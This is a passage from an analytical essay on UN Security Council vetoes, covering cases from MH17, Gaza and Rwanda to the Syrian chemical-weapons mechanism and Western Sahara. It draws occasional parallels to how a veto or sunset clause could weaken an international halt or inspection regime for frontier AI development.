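In July 2015 another Russian veto did block a specific legal step, the creation of an international tribunal for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, which had killed 298 people. Eleven members voted for the tribunal, which would have had Chapter VII powers to demand cooperation from every state. Russia said a tribunal would be premature and open to political bias. A Dutch court took up the case instead and convicted three men in their absence in 2022, but it could not oblige Russia to hand them over.

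On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine, the Council finally adopted a resolution on the war. In the short text, drafted by the United States, the Council mourned the loss of life and called for a swift end to the conflict, without mentioning who had started it. Russia vetoed two of the amendments proposed by European members, one reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity and the other calling for a just peace in line with the UN Charter. The unamended text then passed with ten votes. Russia's ambassador said it was imperfect but a starting point.

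Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia abstained. Britain and France could have vetoed the final resolution but let it through. The Council's only resolution on the substance of the war in its first three years therefore assigned no responsibility to Russia, the permanent member that had invaded.

A vote on halting frontier AI would also concern the voters' own conduct, since the United States or China would be deciding whether to stop its own companies. The parallel with Ukraine is loose, because those drafts made demands of Russia alone. A halt would restrict all the veto holders at once, so each would gain something from the others' compliance.

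### Gaza

Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. Israel's military response had killed more than 65,000 people in Gaza by September 2025, according to the territory's health ministry. The United States, Israel's main arms supplier, vetoed six draft resolutions that called for a pause in the fighting or a ceasefire.

| Date | What the draft sought | For–against–abstaining | The US objection |
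|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Humanitarian pauses | 12–1–2 | No mention of Israel's right to defend itself |
| 8 December 2023 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | No condemnation of the Hamas attack; Hamas could attack again |
| 20 February 2024 | Immediate humanitarian ceasefire | 13–1–1 | Risk to negotiations on freeing hostages |
| 20 November 2024 | Unconditional and permanent ceasefire | 14–1–0 | Ceasefire not tied to the release of hostages |
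| 4 June 2025 | Permanent ceasefire and unrestricted aid | 14–1–0 | No condemnation of Hamas or call for it to disarm |
| 18 September 2025 | Permanent ceasefire and unrestricted aid | 14–1–0 | No condemnation of Hamas or recognition of Israel's right to defend itself |

The United States also blocked a Russian amendment on 22 December 2023, and Security Council Report includes this vote in its list of vetoes. Council members had spent days negotiating a resolution on aid that Washington could accept, and had removed a call for an urgent suspension of hostilities, which Russia proposed restoring. Ten members supported the amendment and four abstained. The Council then adopted the resolution without the call.

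Russia and China also vetoed American drafts on Gaza. On 25 October 2023 they blocked a draft that called for humanitarian pauses, objecting that it did not call for a ceasefire. Ten members had voted for it. On 22 March 2024 they blocked another, which had eleven votes in favour and described a ceasefire as imperative. Russia and China said that it still did not demand one.

Three days later the Council adopted Resolution 2728, which demanded an immediate ceasefire for the roughly two weeks left of Ramadan. Fourteen members voted for it and the United States abstained. American officials called the resolution non-binding, which other members disputed. Neither Israel nor Hamas stopped fighting.

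The Council took four other main decisions on the war in this period. In November 2023 it called for extended humanitarian pauses, and in December for more aid. In June 2024 it endorsed an American plan for a three-phase ceasefire. The fighting went on for another seven months before mediators secured a truce, which broke down in March 2025. Mediators secured a second truce in October 2025. That November the Council endorsed President Trump's plan for Gaza and authorised an international force, with thirteen votes in favour and Russia and China abstaining.

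The vetoed drafts probably would not have ended the war in Gaza by themselves. None of them provided for sanctions or an arms embargo, and Israel and Hamas both kept fighting after the Council demanded a ceasefire in March 2024. A Council demand might have had more effect if the United States had backed it by withholding weapons. American vetoes and arms supplies to Israel were part of the same policy, so the effect of changing only the vote would not show what a different policy could have done.

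Permanent members sometimes changed position when they were protecting an ally. Over eight months the United States went from vetoing a pause in Gaza to abstaining on a ceasefire demand and then to sponsoring its own ceasefire plan. Russia agreed in 2013 to a resolution requiring Syria to give up its chemical weapons, but it showed no comparable movement over its own invasion of Ukraine. Three conflicts are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this difference, because a protecting power can decide that its ally should make a concession without bearing all of the loss itself.

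### The war with Iran

Two of the vetoes that Russia and China cast jointly in 2026 arose from the conflict with Iran. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February. Iran attacked ships and Gulf states that host American forces, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

Bahrain circulated a draft resolution on 21 March, working with the other Gulf monarchies and Jordan. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes how the text changed over six revisions:

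| Stage | What states could do to keep the strait open |
|---|---|
| First draft | Use "all necessary means" under Chapter VII, with no end date |
| Third revision | Use force, but without an explicit reference to Chapter VII |
| Fourth revision | Use force in the strait and adjacent waters, with a time limit of at least six months |
| Later compromise | Use "all defensive means necessary" |
| Final text | Coordinate defensive efforts such as escorts, which the Council "strongly encourages" |

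China and Russia twice broke silence, meaning that they objected before the deadline after which the text would have counted as agreed. France, another permanent member, also broke silence because it wanted any use of force limited to defence. France eventually voted for the resolution, but its objection had helped to weaken it.

The vote took place on 7 April, hours before President Trump's deadline for Iran to reopen the strait or face attacks on its power plants and bridges. Eleven members voted in favour, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. Russia and China said the draft ignored the American and Israeli strikes that had led to the crisis. In the General Assembly, Russia's representative said the draft would have become "a carte blanche for the continuation of aggressive actions", according to the United Nations' *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*.

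That objection fits the first draft better than the one Russia and China vetoed. The final text, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Gulf-led Security Council Resolution on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), did not authorise the use of force. But it did determine that Iran's actions threatened international peace. American attacks were expected that night, so Russia and China had some reason to fear that Washington would use the finding to justify them politically.

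The veto blocked this finding, a demand that Iran stop attacking ships, and monthly reports from the Secretary-General, but states could still escort their vessels because they already had the right to defend them. Britain had hosted talks among 40 countries on 2 April about a coalition to reopen the strait. The draft noted that attacks had continued after an earlier resolution that year, and according to Millennium Post's *Russia, China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening Hormuz*, it was doubtful that adoption would have affected the war. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that began the day after the veto, according to Guldogan (2026) in *Iran accuses US, Bahrain of pushing ‘politically motivated’ UN resolution*, although the United States started a naval blockade on 13 April.

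In May the United States and Bahrain tried again with a draft demanding that Iran remove sea mines and stop charging ships illegal tolls. China objected to the draft's use of Chapter VII (The Straits Times, *US-proposed Iran resolution at UN faces likely vetoes from China, Russia*). A revised version dropped the explicit reference to Chapter VII but still warned of possible sanctions. A diplomat told The National that at least 100 countries had promised to co-sponsor it, but the sponsors postponed the vote while they sought more support (*Russia and China raise 'serious concerns' over US-backed UN draft resolution*, 2026).

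The second veto, on 17 September, blocked a one-year extension of the mandate of the experts who monitor the disputed UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. China's representative blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on strikes against Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The extension might have achieved little anyway. The committee the experts were meant to assist had been unable to meet because Council members could not agree on a chair, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*.

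## Rwanda and the veto that is never cast

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days, mostly members of the Tutsi minority but also moderate Hutus. Fifteen days after the killing began, the Security Council voted unanimously to withdraw most of its peacekeepers. No permanent member cast a veto over Rwanda that year, so the Council's failure does not appear in veto statistics.

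There are two main explanations. Members may have held back stronger proposals because they expected a veto, or the states capable of intervening may not have wanted to. An independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, searched the UN's archives, and the UN published the inquiry's report in December 1999. Governments have since released hundreds of cables about the Council's closed meetings.

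### A small force with a narrow mandate

In August 1993 the Rwandan government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel movement, signed a peace agreement that called for an international force. Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian general, led a scouting mission and estimated that the force needed 4,500 troops. UN officials believed the Council would not accept that many. The United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and even France, which wanted a mission, thought 1,000 would be enough. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked for 2,548.

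The mandate shrank as well. According to a US cable released by the Clinton Library (2026), France circulated a draft to the five permanent members in September 1993 that would have made the force guarantee security throughout the country. In the resolution of 5 October, the Council asked the force only to contribute to security in the capital, Kigali, within a weapons-controlled area "established by the parties". The quoted phrase came out of negotiations in which the United States proposed several amendments that weakened the mandate. The Council also left out Boutros-Ghali's suggestion that the peacekeepers help recover weapons.

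American officials considered a veto at this stage. The National Security Archive's *1994 Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation* (2015), a collection of declassified US records, includes a State Department cable of 28 September 1993 stating that if the draft had ten votes, "we may have to say no with a veto." Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador, warned that if the United States cast a veto, it would almost certainly lose the French troops it wanted to keep in Somalia. The United States then supported the Rwandan mission in exchange for France staying in Somalia.

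On 11 January 1994 Dallaire, now commander of the force, warned UN headquarters of a possible plan for mass murder. An informant who trained a Hutu militia had said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and that his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Dallaire intended to seize a cache of at least 135 weapons within 36 hours.

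Headquarters refused because it considered the raid outside the mandate. It told Dallaire to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and to inform the Belgian, French and American embassies. Nobody informed the Council as a whole. The United Nations inquiry accepted the officials' reading of the mandate but concluded that they should have told the Council how dangerous the mandate's limits were. The killing began 85 days after the warning, and in that time the Council never had to decide whether to let Dallaire act.

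### Fifteen days to cut the force

On the evening of 6 April, unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali. Soldiers and militia set up roadblocks within hours and began killing Tutsi and opposition politicians. The next day, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers.

Belgium first asked for a stronger mandate. On 8 April its foreign minister urged the UN to let the force protect threatened Rwandans and help foreigners leave. The same day, Belgium's UN ambassador reported that several permanent members had told him the Council would not turn the mission into a peace enforcement operation. On 12 April Belgium announced that it would withdraw its troops, the best equipped in the force, and began lobbying for the entire mission to leave.

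Some American officials had reached that position earlier. On 9 April Richard Clarke, who handled peacekeeping on the White House's National Security Council staff, proposed working with France to build consensus for ending the mission.

On 13 April Nigeria, on behalf of the Council's non-aligned members, presented a draft to strengthen the force. A Czech cable from that day, listed in an index from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, reported general agreement that a complete withdrawal was out of the question. Two days later the United States called for a complete withdrawal. The State Department's *To US Mission to the United Nations, New York* (1994) instructed American diplomats to oppose any effort to keep the force in Rwanda. Britain and Russia preferred to leave a small group behind, and the United States said later that day that it could accept this.

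Boutros-Ghali's report of 20 April offered the Council the options of strengthening, reducing or withdrawing the force. He says his spokesman told the press that he preferred strengthening it, but the report did not recommend this. On 21 April the Council voted to reduce the force to about 270. Nigeria said the non-aligned members would have preferred a stronger force but could not support one because the political will was lacking.

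The voting rule favoured keeping the force. On 5 April, the day before the attack on the plane, the Council had extended the mission's mandate until 29 July. Without a further decision, the mandate would have continued. The United States therefore needed nine votes to end it, and on 14 April American diplomats estimated they did not have them. A week later, any permanent member that wanted the force to stay, or any seven other members, could have blocked the reduction.

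But blocking the reduction would not have kept the troops in Rwanda, even though the mandate would have stayed the same, because governments could withdraw their troops without the Council's permission. Belgium was already doing so, and Bangladesh had indicated that it might follow. An AI halt that relied on inspectors lent by member states would have the same weakness, since it could remain legally in force after the inspectors had left.

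### A larger force on paper

By 29 April an estimated 200,000 people had died. Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider and to think about using force, either directly or through willing states. On 3 May his representative reported after consultations that there was "no support from any delegation" for enforcement action. Every delegation wanted the consent of both Rwandan sides, one of which was carrying out the massacres.

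The Council spent the next two weeks discussing how large a new force should be and what it should do. On the last day of negotiations, the United States proposed making deployment depend more explicitly on the parties' consent and delaying its later phases. A State Department paper of 16 May, prepared for senior officials, opposed strengthening the force. The RPF also objected, saying about 2,500 troops would be enough, but the Council authorised 5,500 on 17 May.

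| Date in 1994 | Days since 6 April | Step | Size of the UN force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 0 | Attack on the president's plane | About 2,500 in place |
| 21 April | 15 | Council reduces the force | About 270 authorised |
| 29 April | 23 | Boutros-Ghali asks the Council to reconsider | No change |
| 17 May | 41 | Council enlarges the force | 5,500 authorised |
| 19 June | 74 | Boutros-Ghali reports on deployment | 503 in place |
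| 22 June | 77 | Council authorises a French-led operation | Separate from the UN force |
| 25 July | 110 | RPF has won the war and formed a government | 550 in place |

The Council took 18 days to approve a new mandate after Boutros-Ghali's request. Deployment took much longer, and 69 days after the mandate was approved the UN had a tenth of the authorised troops. A few African governments were willing to contribute soldiers if others paid for and transported them, but the UN received few firm offers.

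France moved much faster. On 20 June it formally offered to lead a temporary operation with Senegal, and the Council authorised it under Chapter VII two days later. Ten members voted in favour, while Brazil, China, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan abstained. Many ambassadors distrusted the plan, partly because France had been a close ally of Habyarimana's government. Britain and the United States voted for it, although in private the British ambassador, Sir David Hannay, called it "crazy" and US diplomats called it "disastrous", according to a New Zealand cable cited by Dobbs (2014) in *Inside the UN Security Council*.

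### Fear of a veto or lack of will

Security Council Report lists Rwanda among cases where permanent members used explicit or implicit veto threats to prevent meaningful action. The records give this view some support. American officials discussed a veto in 1993, permanent members warned Belgium in April 1994 that a stronger mandate would not pass, and Nigeria's draft never came to a vote.

None of this shows that a veto threat stopped a proposal that would otherwise have succeeded. The warning to Belgium may have been a veto threat or an accurate forecast of how the Council would vote. UN officials cut Dallaire's figure of 4,500 because they expected too little support in the Council, but that could mean they expected an American veto, too few votes or too little money. The United States also contributed the most to the UN's peacekeeping budget, so its objections would have carried weight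 even without a veto.

The evidence for a lack of will is stronger. Capable states had troops close enough to act. French aircraft landed in Kigali early on 8 April, and Belgium, Italy and the United States also organised evacuations, but these were for foreigners. About 2,000 Rwandans had taken refuge with Belgian peacekeepers at a school in the city. The Belgians left on 11 April, after French troops had evacuated the foreigners, and the soldiers and militia waiting outside massacred many of the Rwandans.

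The months after 17 May provide the best test of whether the main obstacle was fear of a veto or a lack of will. The Council had by then approved a larger force, so no member could veto its creation, but governments still did not supply the troops. If they had been held back mainly by fear of a veto, they should have offered troops once the resolution passed. The French operation also suggests that the main obstacle was a lack of will, since the Council approved it within two days once a capable state had volunteered.

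The test is imperfect because governments may have been more reluctant to send soldiers in May than in early April, before Belgium left and the existing force fell apart. Records from the first two weeks could settle the matter better. Evidence of nine firm votes for Nigeria's draft would suggest that the veto mattered. So would a government's offer of troops on condition that the Council strengthened the mandate, or a note from a sponsor saying that they dropped the draft because a permanent member had promised to vote against it. The declassified records that Dobbs and the National Security Archive describe contain none of these. Dobbs concludes that the non-aligned states tried to strengthen the force but failed to provide the necessary resources.

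The title of the National Security Archive collection attributes the withdrawal to the White House and to equivocation at the UN. The documents show that American officials pushed for a withdrawal before Belgium did. But the United States failed to get the complete withdrawal it wanted, and Britain and Russia supported the reduction for reasons of their own. Hannay argued on 14 April that protecting civilians was "simply not achievable" with the resources the UN had. The United Nations inquiry likewise blamed a general lack of resources and will.

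Abolishing the veto would therefore probably not have changed the Council's decisions in April and May 1994. A resolution for a stronger force would still have needed nine votes, and if no permanent member supported it, all nine would have had to come from the ten elected members. One of those ten was Rwanda, whose ambassador represented the government responsible for the genocide. Even if the resolution had passed, member states would still have had to send the troops. For the same reason, the later pledges not to veto action against mass atrocities would have made little difference.

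The veto may have mattered more in the autumn of 1993. If the United States had been unable to block the mission, the ten members reported to support it could have insisted on a broader mandate. Headquarters might then have let Dallaire seize the weapons in January. The inquiry thought that the cache was too small to determine the course of the genocide, but that forbidding the raid showed the militia that the peacekeepers would not act forcefully. It also judged that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. But the actual force lacked training and had only five roadworthy armoured vehicles, and a broader mandate alone would not have solved those problems.

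### Counting hidden vetoes

A hidden veto is hard to count because it often leaves no public record. According to Security Council Report, sponsors usually circulate a draft as an official Council document only when they expect it to pass. Diplomats may remember an explicit threat, but whether someone made an implicit one can be a matter of interpretation. In the Rwandan case, researchers obtained nearly 300 cables from four countries, most of them about twenty years later. When the US government released its cable on its call for a full withdrawal, reviewers removed the key passages, although Britain, New Zealand and the Czech Republic had already published their own accounts.

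Members without a veto can also weaken what the Council says. On 30 April 1994 the Council issued a statement on Rwanda without the word "genocide". Hannay reported that Rwanda's ambassador had persuaded other non-aligned members to keep it out. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members, so Rwanda had the same power to block one as the United States. In June China objected to the same word in a draft resolution, and the sponsors changed it to "acts of genocide". China's objection looks more like a hidden veto, although the change had little practical effect.

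Sri Lanka and Sudan raise similar problems. In early 2009, as Sri Lanka's army trapped Tamil rebels and large numbers of civilians on a narrow strip of coast, the Council discussed the fighting only informally. China and Russia opposed putting it on the formal agenda. But agenda decisions are procedural and can't be vetoed, so nine members could have overruled them. The supporters of a formal meeting may have lacked the votes. In July 2004, the sponsors of a draft on Darfur, in western Sudan, removed the word "sanctions" after objections from China and several other members, including Pakistan and Algeria, which had no veto. Sudan does appear in the veto statistics for November 2024, when Russia vetoed a draft on Sudan's civil war.

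Security Council Report proposes that an impartial think tank or academic institution keep a systematic record of veto threats. Its researchers would regularly ask Council members whether anyone had written a draft resolution, what it contained, which permanent member had threatened to veto it and how. They would record the exact message if the threat was only implied, and explain any disagreement between accounts.

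Such a record would be more useful if it also noted how many members supported each draft and what resources they had offered. Without that information, it could list Nigeria's draft of April 1994 as blocked by a hidden veto even if the draft never had nine votes or any offers of troops.

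## Vetoes that end investigations and monitoring

The Council usually sets up investigators and monitors for a fixed term, often a year. Creating such a body takes nine votes and no veto, and so does renewing it each time the term runs out. A permanent member can therefore close the body by vetoing one renewal. If the body had no end date, that member would need nine votes, and no veto from the other four permanent members, to close it.

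A sunset clause also gives the permanent members leverage. A member willing to let the body expire can demand changes to it, or concessions on another subject, in return for not vetoing its renewal. The clause is also useful because it makes the Council check whether the body is still needed, and because a government that would never accept a permanent investigator may accept one for a year.

### Naming the users of chemical weapons

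Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but reports of gas attacks continued. The Fact-Finding Mission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, could establish whether an attack had involved chemical weapons but had no authority to name the attacker. In August 2015, on the initiative of Russia and the United States, the Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

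The Mechanism had a three-member panel supported by professional investigators, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. *Chemical and biological security threats*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the six attacks the Mechanism had attributed by the end of its work. The panel held the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017. It blamed Islamic State for sulphur mustard attacks on Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016.

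On 4 April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed about 100 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-west Syria. Another 200 survived acute exposure. In its *Seventh report* (2017), dated 26 October, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism examined eight scenarios and narrowed the likely source of the sarin to a bomb dropped from an aircraft or a device set off on the ground. Experts thought an aerial bomb had most likely made the crater from which the sarin spread, because a ground explosion would have done more damage around it. Two witnesses had filmed explosions across the town between 6:42 and 6:52 on the morning of the attack, when a Syrian military aircraft was in the immediate vicinity. Laboratory tests indicated that the sarin was made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile.

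No single piece of this evidence was conclusive. The chemical match showed where the ingredient came from, but not who had used it. The experts could not completely rule out a ground device, and the panel could not establish the type of aircraft or the base it had flown from. The panel was confident because the evidence as a whole was consistent. The Syrian government gave conflicting accounts. In April it announced that its air force had bombed the town with conventional weapons around midday, but an air force representative later told the investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

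### Four failed renewals

The Mechanism's mandate was set to expire in mid-November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report was due, the United States called a vote on renewing the mandate for one year. Nebenzya, the Russian ambassador, proposed adjourning until 7 November so that members could read the report first. He lost that procedural vote by eight to four, with three abstentions, and then vetoed the renewal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*.

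Britain wanted to vote before the report came out so that the renewal would not depend on whom the investigators blamed. Several members also remembered that the Mechanism had lost about six months of work and many experienced staff after a late renewal the previous year. Nebenzya replied that his veto changed nothing for the moment, because the investigators could continue until their mandate expired.

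Three more attempts followed in November:

| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | US draft, one year | 11–2–2 | Abstained |
| 16 November | Revised US draft, one year | 11–2–2 | Abstained |
| 16 November | Russian draft, one year with new instructions | 4–7–4 | In favour |
| 17 November | Japanese draft, 30 days | 12–2–1 | Abstained |

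Russia vetoed three American and Japanese drafts, and Bolivia also voted against them. Kazakhstan abstained on the first draft and Egypt on the second. China abstained on all three, arguing that the Council should stay united and keep negotiating over the Mechanism's methods.

The revised American draft included some of Russia's requests. It stressed high standards of evidence, encouraged the Mechanism to exchange information about attacks by armed groups, and asked it to tell the Council when it could not reach a site. Nebenzya called the changes superficial. Russia's own draft would have expressed regret over the lack of site visits and asked for teams to go to Khan Shaykhun and to Shayrat, the airbase under investigation.

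The two sides also fought over the order of the votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions*. Russia asked for its draft to be voted on second and withdrew it when the Council refused. After Russia vetoed the American draft, Bolivia reintroduced the Russian one, so it came second after all. Going second was probably an advantage, because members would then have to choose between Russia's terms and no Mechanism. Only four members voted for the draft, five short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without the opposition of Britain, France and the United States.

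Japan made the last attempt to extend the Mechanism, a few hours before its mandate ran out. Its draft would have added 30 days and asked the Secretary-General to propose improvements to the Mechanism's structure and methods within 20 days. Egypt and Kazakhstan, which had wanted better methods, voted for it. The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, pointed out that much of the wording came from Russia's draft. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), Nebenzya said he had already told members that he could not support a short technical extension, and that Russia would accept an extension only if the Mechanism's basic flaws were corrected. The draft failed, and the Mechanism closed at midnight.

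### The dispute over method

Russia's most serious complaint was that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. Edmond Mulet, the Guatemalan diplomat who headed the Mechanism, answered it on 7 November at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). He agreed that a visit might have been useful but said the town was too dangerous. The Nusrah Front, an al-Qaeda offshoot, controlled it, and UN security staff had warned of artillery fire and air strikes. According to the report, the crater had also been disturbed after the attack and later filled with concrete.

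Investigators visited Shayrat but took no samples. Mulet said the base covered about ten square kilometres, and that if a single chemical bomb had left from there, investigators had little chance of finding a trace without knowing where to look.

Russia also objected that the physical evidence lacked a complete chain of custody, the record of who had handled it. The objection mattered because some samples had come through non-governmental organisations working in rebel areas. But the Syrian government had also supplied samples, and laboratories found the same marker chemicals in both sets. Those markers matched material the OPCW had collected from Syria's stockpile in 2014, and Mulet said they would be very difficult to copy.

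Russia suspected that the rebels had staged the attack. The panel had considered this and found nothing to prove it, though it recorded some irregularities, such as hospital records with admission times earlier than the attack. It judged that these did not undermine its findings. Haley asked why Russia found flaws only when the evidence pointed to Syria, since the investigators had used the same methods when they blamed Islamic State.

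The criticism had some merit, and Russia was not alone in making it. Egypt wanted visits to the sites, and Ethiopia had doubts about the report's conclusions. Both still voted for the Japanese draft, which would have kept the investigators at work while the Council discussed improvements. It is hard to explain Russia's refusal of even a 30-day extension by concern about method alone. Russia may have hoped that the deadline would force the others to accept its terms, or preferred to have no Mechanism at all. The sunset clause let it pursue either aim without convincing anyone that the methods were unsound.

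### A new investigator in The Hague

The Fact-Finding Mission survived the vetoes because it belonged to the OPCW and did not need a mandate from the Council. But it could not name attackers. On 2 November 2017, two weeks before the Mechanism closed, the Mission reported that sarin was more than likely used at Ltamenah, in western Syria, on 30 March that year. Sweden's ambassador said there were still 60 alleged attacks to deal with.

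In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution to create a new investigative body, and China abstained. Britain and its allies then went to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of whom has a veto. If the members fail to reach consensus, they can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. At a special session in June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

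Russia, Syria and Iran were among those voting against. Russia argued that the treaty gave the OPCW a technical role and that only the Security Council could assign blame. Supporters replied that the treaty's members are responsible for overseeing compliance, and that a ban means little if nobody can identify who broke it. Opponents tried to block the OPCW's next budget, which included money for the work, and lost by 99 to 27.

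The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, whose mandate has no annual expiry date. In April 2020, in its first report, the team attributed three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, including the one on 30 March, to the Syrian air force. In January 2023 it held the air force responsible for the Douma attack, in which 43 people had died. In these cases the Russian vetoes delayed the findings by years but did not prevent them.

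Syria had received the Mechanism's investigators in Damascus and at Shayrat, but it refused to let the new team into the country. The team had to rely on samples, witnesses and images gathered elsewhere. Russia's objection about site visits therefore applied even more strongly, and Russia rejected the team's findings.

It is hard to tell whether the gap between the two investigators encouraged further attacks. Sweden had warned in November 2017 that attacks might increase without the Mechanism, and the Douma attack came less than five months after it closed. But the Khan Shaykhun attack happened while the Mechanism was still operating, after it had already blamed the Syrian government for three other attacks.

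### Aid crossings into Syria

Russia used the same kind of deadline to reduce UN aid to rebel-held areas of Syria. In July 2014 the Council authorised the UN to bring aid through four border crossings, two from Turkey and one each from Iraq and Jordan. UN agencies had to notify the Syrian government but did not need its consent. Russia argued that this violated Syria's sovereignty, that armed groups diverted supplies, and that aid should go through Damascus instead.

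In December 2019 Russia and China vetoed a renewal that would have kept three crossings open for a year. In January 2020 the Council authorised two crossings for six months. That July the two countries vetoed two further drafts, and the Council then kept only one crossing, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border. Sponsors accepted the smaller arrangement each time because they would otherwise have lost the authorisation altogether.

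On 11 July 2023, a day after the UN's authorisation to use the Bab al-Hawa crossing expired, Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. A Russian draft for a six-month renewal, with conditions closer to what Damascus wanted, received two votes. Two days after the veto, the Syrian government offered to let the UN use the crossing with its permission, initially on terms that the UN considered unacceptable. The two sides reached an agreement in August, and UN trucks returned to the crossing in September.

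Some aid had continued in the meantime through two other crossings, which the Syrian government had opened after the earthquakes of February 2023. The lasting effect was that the UN, which had been able to deliver aid without the government's consent, now depended on consent that the government could withdraw.

### The North Korea panel

The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons programme since 2006, and in 2009 it created a panel of experts to report on violations. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel had to be renewed every year. By early 2024 the experts were looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Security Council Report notes this as one of several times China did not join a Russian veto.

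Russia said the panel had become biased and that the sanctions should come up for regular review. It had asked for the sanctions to have an end date too, in return for renewing the panel. If the other Council members had agreed, Russia could later have ended the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. They refused, and the panel closed on 30 April 2024 while the sanctions stayed in force.

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the old panel's work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, which was the subject Russia had the most to fear from the old panel investigating. Russia cannot veto the new team, but it takes no part in it and does not recognise its authority. The old panel had experts from all five permanent members,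 which made its findings harder to dismiss as the view of one side.

### Western Sahara

On 30 October 2026 the Council lost its monitoring mission in Western Sahara, although almost every member had been willing to continue it in some form. Morocco controls most of the territory, a former Spanish colony, while the Polisario Front, which Algeria supports, wants it to be independent. The mission was meant to prepare a referendum, which never took place because the two sides could not agree on who should vote.

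The Security Council renewed its Western Sahara mission in 2024 with 12 votes in favour and abstentions by Russia and Mozambique, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends UN Mission for Referendum in Western Sahara* (2024). A year later the United States, which drafts these texts, used the renewal to endorse Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. That resolution received 11 votes in favour and three abstentions, according to Africanews' *UN Security Council backs Morocco's Western Sahara plan in divisive vote* (2025). Russia could have vetoed it, but a veto would have closed the mission.

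In 2026 the United States proposed a draft that went further. Besides replacing the mission, it would have called autonomy under Morocco the "only feasible" basis for a solution and removed the "R" for referendum from the mission's acronym, according to allAfrica's *U.S. and Russia Block Competing UN Resolutions On Western Sahara*. This time Russia vetoed the draft. Nebenzya said the Council could not decide questions of sovereignty in advance.

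The United States voted against Russia's rival draft, a plain one-year extension, and eleven members abstained, according to Boston 25 News. Even if six of those eleven had supported it, the United States could have vetoed it. Each side could therefore block the other's terms, and the mission could continue only if one gave way.

The mission stopped work on 1 November, and a smaller team took over to dispose of its equipment. It had about 160 military observers and 180 civilian and affiliated staff, according to Pan-African News Wire's *UN ‘Stands Ready’ to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts as MINURSO Mission Ends* (2026). The first five observers flew home on 16 November. On 1 December the last 30 left their five posts east of the berm, the sand wall between the Moroccan-held area and the rest of the territory. By then 41 others had gone home, and the UN still had staff at four posts west of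 the wall, according to Infobae's *La ONU retira a 30 observadores del Sáhara Occidental* (2026). The official in charge expects the withdrawal to finish and the headquarters to close by the end of January 2027, according to Agence Afrique.

Morocco, one of the parties under observation, welcomed the closure. Its royal cabinet argued that the Council should now drop the subject and that the UN envoy's briefings were no longer necessary, according to allAfrica's *Morocco Lauds End of 35-Year Minurso Mission in Sahara*. The UN says the envoy will continue his work. Algeria thanked Russia after the vote, and the Polisario Front said it was satisfied that the American draft had failed. Both then regretted the loss of the mission. The veto had blocked a text that favoured Morocco, but the resulting closure of the mission also favoured Morocco.

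The practical loss is uncertain. The ceasefire had already collapsed in 2020, and Morocco said the mission had failed to monitor it. But observers had patrolled daily and investigated incidents. Hamish Kinnear, an analyst quoted in La Nación's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires*, thought their presence had helped contain the fighting. If the conflict gets worse, outsiders will find it harder to establish who is responsible.

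### Consequences for an AI monitor

Suppose the United States and China create a joint inspectorate for large data centres and must agree each year to renew its mandate. In the tenth month, inspectors report that one of the two countries has probably carried out a banned training run. Their evidence has gaps, as evidence about secret activity usually does. The accused country can call the methods flawed and refuse to renew the mandate. Inspections would then end two months later, without that country having to leave the agreement or admit anything.

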